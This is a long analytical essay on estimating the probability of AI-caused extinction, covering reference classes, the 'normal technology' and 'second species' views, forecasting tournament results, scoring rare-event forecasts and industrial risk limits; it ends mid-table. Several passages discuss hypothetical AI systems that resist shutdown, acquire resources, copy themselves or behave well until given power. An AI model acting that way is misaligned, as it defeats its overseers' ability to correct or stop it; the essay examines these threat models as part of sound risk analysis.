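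Reference classes can also help check an argument about AI, even if they can't supply the probability of a catastrophe. Some years ago, people argued that AI had reached roughly the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match a human brain. But around 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec already thought that machines had recently reached insect level, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated the same milestone to the 1970s. These earlier claims were a good reason to distrust the impression that AI had only just reached insect level.

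### What people call the outside view

The dispute is harder to follow because people use "outside view" for much more than counting past cases. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists things he had heard called by that name, including reference classes, extending a trend, averaging the results of several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to surveys or markets, starting from an intuition that something is rare, and dismissing a claim because it sounds weird. One well-known model of when powerful AI will arrive is on both this list and his list of things people call the inside view. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

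Kokotajlo mainly worries that the other methods get undeserved credibility. There is good evidence that people forecast some things better when they look up how similar cases turned out. Someone who says that AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may seem to have the support of this evidence when he only means that it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo likes reference classes and wants people to keep using them, but he also wants people to name the method they are using, which makes it easier to ask which class they chose and why.

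Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. One reviewer of the post pointed out that people also misuse the word "truth", and nobody proposes to drop it. Another reader thought the two lists reflect a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Kokotajlo called a milder version of his advice very sensible, but stood by the original. Either version would improve most arguments about AI risk, because both lead people to say whether they are counting anything, and if so what.

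Kokotajlo also credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the point that much of what is called reference class forecasting is only analogy. A proper class should have more members, and they should resemble the new case more closely. One test is whether AI differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. The megafauna are an analogy by this test, because mammoths and giant kangaroos were both large, slow-breeding animals that met human hunters, and had much more in common with each other than with a civilisation that builds its own rival. Inventions vary so much that AI fits among them more easily, but that variety also makes their average record a weaker guide to any one of them.

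An analogy can still make a danger more believable. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects historical cases in which patterns similar to those people fear from superintelligent AI caused serious harm. Such a catalogue can show that a pattern is real, but it can't provide a base rate because it leaves out the cases in which the same pattern did no harm.

Kokotajlo illustrates analogy with someone torn between seeing AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. These are probably the two most influential ways of classifying AI, and each depends on a claim about how AI would affect the world.

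### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the first classification in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They claim that new AI capabilities affect society only through a long, slow process, which gives people time to notice problems and fix them.

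Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide the process into four stages. In his example, a company develops a language model, someone builds a code editor on top of it, individuals start making simple apps with the editor, and eventually people get used to software made specially for them. Each stage takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and retrain their workers. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because engineers can't let a car learn from millions of real crashes.

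The essay uses a reference class to predict how fast AI will spread, though the two people who wrote it reject reference classes for AI extinction. These positions are consistent. A hospital buying diagnostic software is a lot like a hospital buying earlier software, so the record of past adoption is a reasonable guide. The essay gives no probability of catastrophe, and its account of slow adoption doesn't imply one.

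The argument about catastrophe relies on a second claim, that people can keep control of AI systems without first making sure the systems share their aims. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and considers stealing them. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run anything important. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will follow orders too literally, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well in minor jobs in order to be given major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem, and note that people have an advantage because they can examine a system's internal workings.

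Rapid adoption of AI in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences would count against their view. So would serious harm from a system that its developer is still training or testing, since they expect risks to come mainly from deployment. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction is hard to settle because some experiments test whether an AI can talk people into giving their £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity without any AI involved.

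In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about their view, because it concerns how fast AI affects society, not how fast its capabilities improve. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

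*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. They explain there that slow adoption supports their view of jobs but not their view of misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. For misuse, they rely on strengthening society's defences. An AI system acting on its own wouldn't have to wait for companies to adopt it either. The forty-year delay with electricity is therefore good evidence about how soon AI will change office work, but poor evidence about how likely it is to kill people.

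The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both main claims, arguing that advanced AI won't necessarily spread slowly and that controlling AI won't be enough if it doesn't share human aims. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, makes some of the same points with different evidence.

### AI as a second intelligent species

The second classification underlies the worry that humanity could come to depend on AI as gorillas depend on humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this comparison, and the researcher Richard Ngo calls the reasoning behind it the second species argument. Carlsmith defends a similar argument.

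It makes two causal claims. The first is that greater capability brings control over the environment, even against the wishes of whoever is already there. The second is that capable systems will have lasting aims, and will acquire resources and avoid being switched off because doing so helps with almost any aim. Without the second claim, AI could be arbitrarily capable and still be a tool that people use, like a calculator.

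In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the first claim by denying that intelligence is a single scale with mice at one end and superintelligent AI at the other. People today can change the planet's climate because they have knowledge and tools that their distant ancestors, who were biologically almost the same, lacked. AI is one of those tools, so the rival to compare it with is a human who is also using AI, not an unaided human.

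This is a good reply as long as the human contributes something. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. They think few important tasks are like chess. If many turn out to be, people using AI will increasingly just watch it work, and the comparison with gorillas will look more apt. The reply also assumes that AI will act in the interests of the people it helps, which those who fear a second species doubt.

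Evidence against the second species view would include highly capable systems that have no lasting aims, or that let people switch them off and change them when they could easily prevent it. The opportunity matters because a system waiting for its chance would behave well until it had one. But people who hold this view have to accept some good behaviour as evidence against it, because if they would treat both obedience and disobedience as signs of danger, neither can support their view. Tests in which a system seems to have a real chance to escape control are more informative than ordinary good conduct, and examining its internal workings may be more informative still.

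Both classifications may apply. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* suggests that even the kind of AI Narayanan and Kapoor expect could amount to a new form of intelligent life, the first humans have dealt with since the Neanderthals. On this view, slow adoption gives people more time but doesn't change what eventually arrives. Africa's lower rate of megafauna extinction might then be a better comparison than the rate in the Americas.

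### Combining classes that disagree

Suppose one class gives a 0.1% chance of extinction and another gives 5%. If w is your probability that the second class is the better guide, your overall estimate is the weighted average

w × 5% + (1 − w) × 0.1%.

| Weight on the 5% class | Overall estimate | Share of the estimate that comes from the 5% class |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 34% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 85% |
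| 50% | 2.55% | 98% |
| 90% | 4.51% | 99.8% |

The lower figure hardly affects the estimate unless you are nearly certain that it is the right one. At equal weights, replacing 0.1% with one in a million lowers the estimate only from 2.55% to 2.50%. Someone arguing that the risk is low therefore gains little by finding an even safer class, and needs to show that the higher-risk class probably doesn't apply.

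People who combine several reference classes can't get the weights from a record of past cases. Kokotajlo criticizes a popular recipe in which people apply some outside-view methods, add some inside-view ones if they feel expert enough, and average the results with intuitive weights. He says this is neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the forecasting tournaments. Publishing the weights at least improves the recipe, because others can then see where they disagree.

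The classes are more useful as a starting point. If you think AI is probably more like an invention than a species, you might begin with a weight of 20% on the 5% class, which gives an estimate of 1.08%. Researchers might then give some very capable systems a convincing opportunity to prevent their own shutdown, and the systems might take it. If you think this result is three times as likely when the species comparison is right, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) multiplies the odds by three, from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the weight to 43% and the estimate to 2.2%. If the systems let people switch them off instead, and you think that is three times as likely when AI is like an invention, the weight falls from 20% to about 8% and the estimate to about 0.5%.

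This method cannot give an estimate above 5%, because the weights only determine where the estimate falls between two fixed numbers. Some evidence should change the numbers themselves. For example, a system that could copy itself onto computers around the world might be more dangerous than any species in the record. A system that people could reliably repair might be safer than most inventions.

An average like this reflects our uncertainty about which class is right, whereas the chance of rain in a rainy month reflects how often it rains. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit us or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of risk speculative, meaning that the true figure may be zero and research could reveal this. They put catastrophe from AI with the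 wrong aims in this category, and contrast it with nuclear war, where most of the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. If they are right, research should eventually move the 2.55% towards the figure for one of the classes. That is a reason to fund the research, but not to ignore the risk in the meantime.

The average is also a poor guide to policy when the two classes favour opposite measures. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it mostly makes a few companies more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the two would work, and look for policies useful either way, such as more transparency from developers.

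Reporting a range of 0.1% to 5% avoids having to weight the classes and shows readers how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference class. But a regulator who won't accept a risk above 1% can't tell from the range whether AI is over the limit. She needs to know how likely each end of the range is, which requires weighting the classes.

### Why more data help the insurer

Insurers face the reference class problem with every driver, but it gets easier as the number of drivers grows. Suppose two companies predict accidents for a million drivers, and both have been right on average about young drivers, village drivers and every other group they checked. They still disagree about 50,000 drivers, for whom one predicts an accident rate of 12% and the other 6%.

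Those 50,000 drivers are a reference class too, so the companies can count how many had accidents. Whatever the rate was, at least one company is wrong by three percentage points or more. If it was 11%, the second company raises its predictions for that group and becomes more accurate. The companies then repeat this with another large group on which they disagree. Every correction reduces a company's average squared error by at least some minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. When it ends, the companies' predictions are close for almost everyone. If their predictions were fairly good to begin with, tens of thousands of records may be enough.

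This doesn't settle the risk of one particular young driver from a village. It only rules out large disagreements over large groups, which is all an insurer needs to stay in business. Human extinction from AI is a single case. If it happens, nobody will be left to correct the forecasts. If it doesn't, we will learn very little about which forecast was better, because survival had a 99.9% chance under one class and a 95% chance under the other. Someone who had given the two classes equal weight would lower the more alarming one from 50% to about 49%.

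## Are forecasters who rely on base rates more accurate about AI risk?

People who forecast human extinction also predict things that resolve within a few years, such as benchmark results and the price of hydrogen. If forecasters who rely on base rates (how often similar things have happened) did better on those questions, we would have some reason to trust them about AI risk too. The closest available test compares AI experts with superforecasters, who tend to start from base rates and have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters give much lower estimates of AI risk than AI experts, but so far they haven't been more accurate about AI.

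### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

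The tournament was also meant to reward accuracy, but forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades. For questions about years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn points by predicting other participants' forecasts. The hope is that someone who thinks hard about a question will be good at predicting the forecasts of others who do the same.

The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter saying 12% or more and another quarter saying 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. A quarter of superforecasters said 1% or more, and another quarter said close to zero. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median was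 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts.

Even 0.38% is far above Freitas-Groff's average for the class of known threats, which was about 0.005% over fifty years. The superforecasters must therefore have used something besides the record of those threats, and the written explanations give some idea of what.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the arguments the teams recorded. One of them, that past predictions of advanced AI have a poor track record, is an appeal to a base rate. One team also cited the base rate when it argued that AI was very unlikely to kill 10% of humanity. But most arguments for low risk were about how a catastrophe would have to happen. Teams pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that people would fight back. The arguments for high risk were also about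 how a catastrophe might happen, such as an AI using up resources that people need or cooling the planet because computers run better in the cold.

The tournament is a poor test of base rates as a method because it compared two groups of forecasters who both relied mostly on the inside view. A superforecaster could have arrived at 0.38% without using a base rate, just by thinking about how hard it would be to kill everyone.

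Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that few participants on either side changed their minds much over four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The same explanation could apply to the superforecasters, who also hardly changed their views and faced little risk of embarrassment over forecasts for 2100.

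Participants with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people, it was 0.24%. However, superforecasters beat experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. They may therefore be able to predict each other's forecasts without being accurate about AI risk.

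The two groups disagreed much less about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid these risks, both gave the largest share to AI. Even a low estimate of the risk can be high enough to make AI a priority.

### Pairing sceptics with worried experts

Some readers of the results, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction. The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023 to find out whether more discussion would help (Rosenberg, Karger et al., *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

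The study recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

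Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. During the study, the median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

Arguments from the other side explain little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six gave a base rate as the reason, having learned more about how often animals went extinct after humans arrived.

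By the end, each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Both sides thought powerful AI was likely, with sceptics giving a 90% chance and the concerned group an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The median forecast for when AI would have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023 was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

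The two groups agreed much more about the long run. Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one of these at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. So the sceptics' very low figure for this century depends heavily on their belief that things will take a long time.

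Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the two sides' starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a few decades unlikely. The concerned group started from the megafauna extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. Both starting points are claims about what has usually happened in the past, so both groups were using base rates, but from different reference classes. One concerned participant, under the alias Wesley, took the variety of classes as a reason to distrust extremely confident starting points. This is a fair objection to a forecast of 0.0001%, but it applies equally to a starting point of 99%.

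It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from these starting points, but the researchers could measure the effect of individual questions that will resolve by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 such questions and collected forecasts on the best 33. One of the most useful was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

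The other 95% does not necessarily come from different starting points. Nobody asked participants how they would react to several of these answers at once, and several surprises together might change their forecasts a lot. There is also a limit to how much a sceptic can expect her forecast to rise. Suppose she gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance. If she thought there was a 20% chance that she would raise this to 1% by 2030, that possibility alone would contribute 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% to her current forecast, which is already more than her total. She therefore has to expect that most news will leave her forecast about the same.

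### What has resolved since

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises how accurate the forecasts were. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened on three tests of language models, and on whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

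| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer on all four, but these are hardly independent tests, because they all depend on how fast language models improved. Someone who was wrong about that in 2022 was likely to get all of them wrong.

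The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

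A simple explanation for both results is that superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which helped their accuracy where change was slow and hurt it where change was fast. This makes their record difficult to use for judging AI risk, since much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will change the world.

Before the accuracy results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that anyone who gives the tournament's AI estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because earlier research found that forecasting experts were more accurate than subject experts. In this tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and the subject experts were more accurate on AI.

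The researchers also compared participants with two simple formulas, which are a purer version of the outside view. One predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either formula. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend.

This is good evidence for using past data on ordinary questions, but weaker evidence for using it to forecast catastrophes. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly, or about unlikely events that didn't happen. A formula that predicts no change will score well every year until a catastrophe happens. It would also have missed the Olympiad gold medal, since no AI had won one before.

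The institute then checked whether the most accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant. But with 38 questions on subjects from bioweapons to solar power, the analysis could easily have missed a modest link between accuracy and good judgment about AI, so it doesn't show that 0.38% and 3% are equally good estimates.

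In 2026 the institute's researchers judged that the median expert in their surveys was probably still underestimating AI progress.

### What an error about speed means for the risk

If superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, it's natural to think they underestimated the risk as well. A survey the institute ran after the tournament gives an idea of how much. It asked participants for the risk of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. (The first row differs from the figures above because not everyone answered the survey. The other two rows are for extinction from any cause.)

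| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

A superforecaster who held the median views in the first two rows, and who thought that only AGI built by 2070 could cause extinction before 2100, would have to put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 0.225/1, or about 23%. If a few years of rapid progress persuaded her that AGI by 2070 was 90% likely, her estimate of extinction by 2100 would quadruple to 0.9%.

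An AI expert with the median views would start at 2/6, or 33%. If he also moves to 90%, his estimate rises from 2% to 5.4%. He is now six times as worried as the superforecaster instead of nine times, but the gap between them has grown from 1.8 percentage points to 4.5. Agreeing about when AGI will arrive would therefore leave most of their disagreement in place. (Real medians can come from different people for each question, so this is only an illustration.)

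The calculation assumes that the superforecaster's 1% stays fixed, but it might not. People who expected slow progress may also have expected plenty of time to find and fix problems. In the second study, the sceptics thought AI would take more than four centuries to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. If that happens in twenty years, some of the danger they assigned to later centuries could arrive in this one, with less preparation.

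On the other hand, we can't infer from a high score on a mathematics test what an AI system will do when somebody tries to switch it off. Rosenberg and colleagues found that most measures of AI capability, such as its near-term economic effects, would do little to change either side's mind. Sceptics said they would change their minds mainly after real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour or the development of lethal technologies. The concerned group said they would do so mainly after news about whether researchers can make AI systems share human aims. The mistake about speed seems to justify raising the superforecasters' estimate several times over, but not replacing it with the experts' estimate.

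### Can anyone score forecasts of rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even a much longer track record couldn't establish which forecasters are more accurate about AI risk, because scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate small risks.

The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event whose real chance is one in a million. If it doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.01² = 0.0001. If she gives a 50% chance to a candidate winning an election, her penalty is 0.25 whoever wins. Exaggerating 2,500 tiny risks in this way would add as much to her total penalty as that one election forecast.

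Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%. They find that a 95% chance of F having the better score needs around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened) and around a trillion with the Brier score.

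G's minimum is ε = 0.01. F and G differ only on events less likely than this, which make up a fraction ε of all events, and the difference there is small. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. Luck gives each forecaster's score a variance of about 0.1 per forecast, so after N forecasts the noise in the average is roughly √(0.1/N). For the noise to be smaller than F's advantage, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

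The mathematics is right, but the example assumes that F and G forecast different events. Most of the noise then comes from who happened to get the harder questions. In a tournament everyone can answer the same questions, and F and G will get exactly the same score on every event with a probability of 1% or more. We only have to look at the difference between their scores, which varies much less. Under the logarithmic score this difference has a mean of about ε²/4 and a variance that is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead we need

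N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 11/ε²,

which is about 110,000 forecasts. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 8/ε², or 80,000. This is still a lot, but it is far less than a trillion. And only 1% of those questions do any work. If a tournament asked only about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she is probably overestimating, because if her forecasts were right, the chance of that result was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If she had said 3% each time, 100 events would be enough to draw the same conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the difficulty when they call this kind of error "empirically undetectable".

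They have a stronger case about AI. The tournament has resolved only 38 questions, and many of those weren't about rare events. A thousand questions about dam failures, coups and reactor accidents could show who exaggerates small risks in general, but a person with good judgment about dams may have poor judgment about AI, for the same reason that dams are a poor reference class for it. Tetlock has acknowledged part of the difficulty. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) starts from the fact that feedback on accuracy comes too slowly for ordinary tournaments to produce useful forecasts of such risks.

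Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they say an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But the rule rewards reporting the average, as they mention in a footnote. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, her best answer is 1%, which is no exaggeration. The 2022 tournament instead used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. If a future tournament does the same, participants could score well by repeating the 2022 medians, which are now public.

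More of the 2022 questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, that will be strong evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better. The forecasts of extinction by 2030 won't help compare the two groups, because both thought it very unlikely (superforecasters put it at one in a million and experts at one in 5,000).

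## How much risk do other hazardous industries accept, and how does a 10% AI risk compare?

People who agree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction can still disagree about whether anyone should take that risk. Regulators of other hazardous industries regularly decide which risks to accept, and many use risk limits, which state the highest probability of a given harm that they will allow. Nuclear and aviation limits look far lower than a 10% risk from AI, but they cover different harms and use different units, so the size of the gap depends on which limit we choose and how we convert it.

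### Starr and the risks people already run

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from accident statistics how much risk society accepts. He had worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial nuclear power. He reasoned that people's behaviour reveals their preferences. If they keep driving although cars kill some of them each year, they presumably think driving is worth the risk.

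*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes his three main results. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. They seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. And the risk they accepted rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous.

Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different results. Some of his evidence that risk rises with the third power of benefit came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their pay. But a miner would earn something even in a perfectly safe job. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work itself, risk rose only in proportion to the remaining pay. Starr had only four data points for involuntary risks, and he placed one of them, natural disasters,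 arbitrarily because disasters have no benefit. The other three fitted something closer to a sixth power. Starr also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

They agreed that people accept more risk when they feel in control, but thought any particular ratio, such as 1,000 to 1, was speculative. They also pointed out that accident records measure how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people believed it was. For example, someone who took up smoking in 1930 had not knowingly accepted the risk of lung cancer.

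Starr also proposed limits for nuclear power, which Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote. His upper limit was a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per person, about the level of risk that he thought people accept in everyday life. His design target was 1 in 100 million, or about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. (The quoted passage also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people a year, which would be 1 in 10 million, so one of the figures must be a slip.)

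### Nuclear limits in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from risks that people already accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the commission compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. Under the safety goals the commission adopted in the 1980s, an accident at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. If ordinary accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 people a year, the plant may add an annual risk of about 1 in 2 million.

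Nobody can check a figure like that by counting deaths, because a plant would have to run for far too long. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the component failures and events that lead to it. The chance of damage to the reactor is easier to calculate than the chance that a particular neighbour dies, so the commission also uses targets for the earlier stages of an accident. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives these as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the core, and 1 in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactive material. To meet the second target, a plant that only just met the first would need its containment building and other defences to prevent a large release in 99 out of 100 core-damage accidents. France uses a stricter figure for reactor failure, 1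 in 100,000.

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so the risk to a country depends on how many reactors it has. If a country ran 100 reactors that each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage, its chance of at least one such accident in ten years would be

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%.

That is close to 10%, but the harm is very different from that of an AI catastrophe. Much of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but nobody died in the accident.

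### The British limits and the duty between them

Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million.

Between these limits, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means making the plant safer until the cost of the next improvement would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The principle goes back to a 1974 British law on health and safety at work.

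For example, suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by it. Over forty years we should expect 0.4 deaths. A filter that halves the risk would prevent 0.2 deaths, which is worth £400,000 if preventing one death is worth £2 million. Even though the risk is already below the upper limit, the operator would probably have to install the filter if it cost £500,000, but not if it cost £50 million.

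Critics find ALARP vague, and some say it discourages innovation. Regulators have to judge each plant separately, since a measure that is cheap at one may be very expensive at another. Behrens and Özcan say that the ALARP duty matters more in Britain than numerical limits. The operator has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough, and update it when the plant changes significantly. In all four industries Behrens and Özcan studied (nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines), the company has to show that its product is safe.

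### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour looks like the strictest of these figures. It comes from a rough calculation that British regulators began in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the same numbers in 1982. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains the calculation.

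1. At the time, severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. The regulators estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them. That gave 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷, or one accident per 10 million hours. They decided that Concorde's systems should do better than this.
3. Adding up every possible hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 "failure conditions" that could destroy it, such as losing all control of the tail. Sharing the total equally gave 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, for each.

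The accident rate came from experience, but the 10% was a rough estimate and the figure of 100 failure conditions was an assumption. If the regulators had assumed 1,000, the limit for each would have been one in 10 billion, and the calculated risk for the whole aircraft would have been the same. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same derivation and adds that the regulators wanted the objective to improve on the existing record.

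The FAA allows more frequent failures when the consequences are milder. A failure that could seriously injure or kill a few passengers may happen about once in 10 million flight-hours, and one that causes passengers physical distress may happen about once in 100,000 flight-hours.

The FAA requires that no single failure destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is, so a design needs backups as well as a low calculated probability of failure. The FAA also warns that its figures aren't goals for the overall accident rate, since they leave out mistakes by pilots and mechanics, whose probabilities it doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate. It has kept the figures since the Concorde programme because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

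### Medicines

Drug regulators judge a medicine by whether its benefits outweigh its harms for the people who will take it, not by a single limit on how dangerous it may be. A drug that kills 1 patient in 100 might be acceptable for a cancer that would otherwise kill most patients within a year, but no regulator would approve it for headaches.

Cancer drugs are the most natural comparison for people who think AI's benefits justify a large risk. However, a cancer drug endangers the same patient it might save, and she can refuse it.

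The table sets the limits side by side.

| Limit | Unit | Harm | Who bears it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (US) | Reactor-year | Damage to the reactor core | Mainly the operator, unless radiation escapes | Behrens and Özcan |
| 1 in a million (US) | Reactor-year | Large release of radioactive material | People around the plant | Behrens and Özcan |
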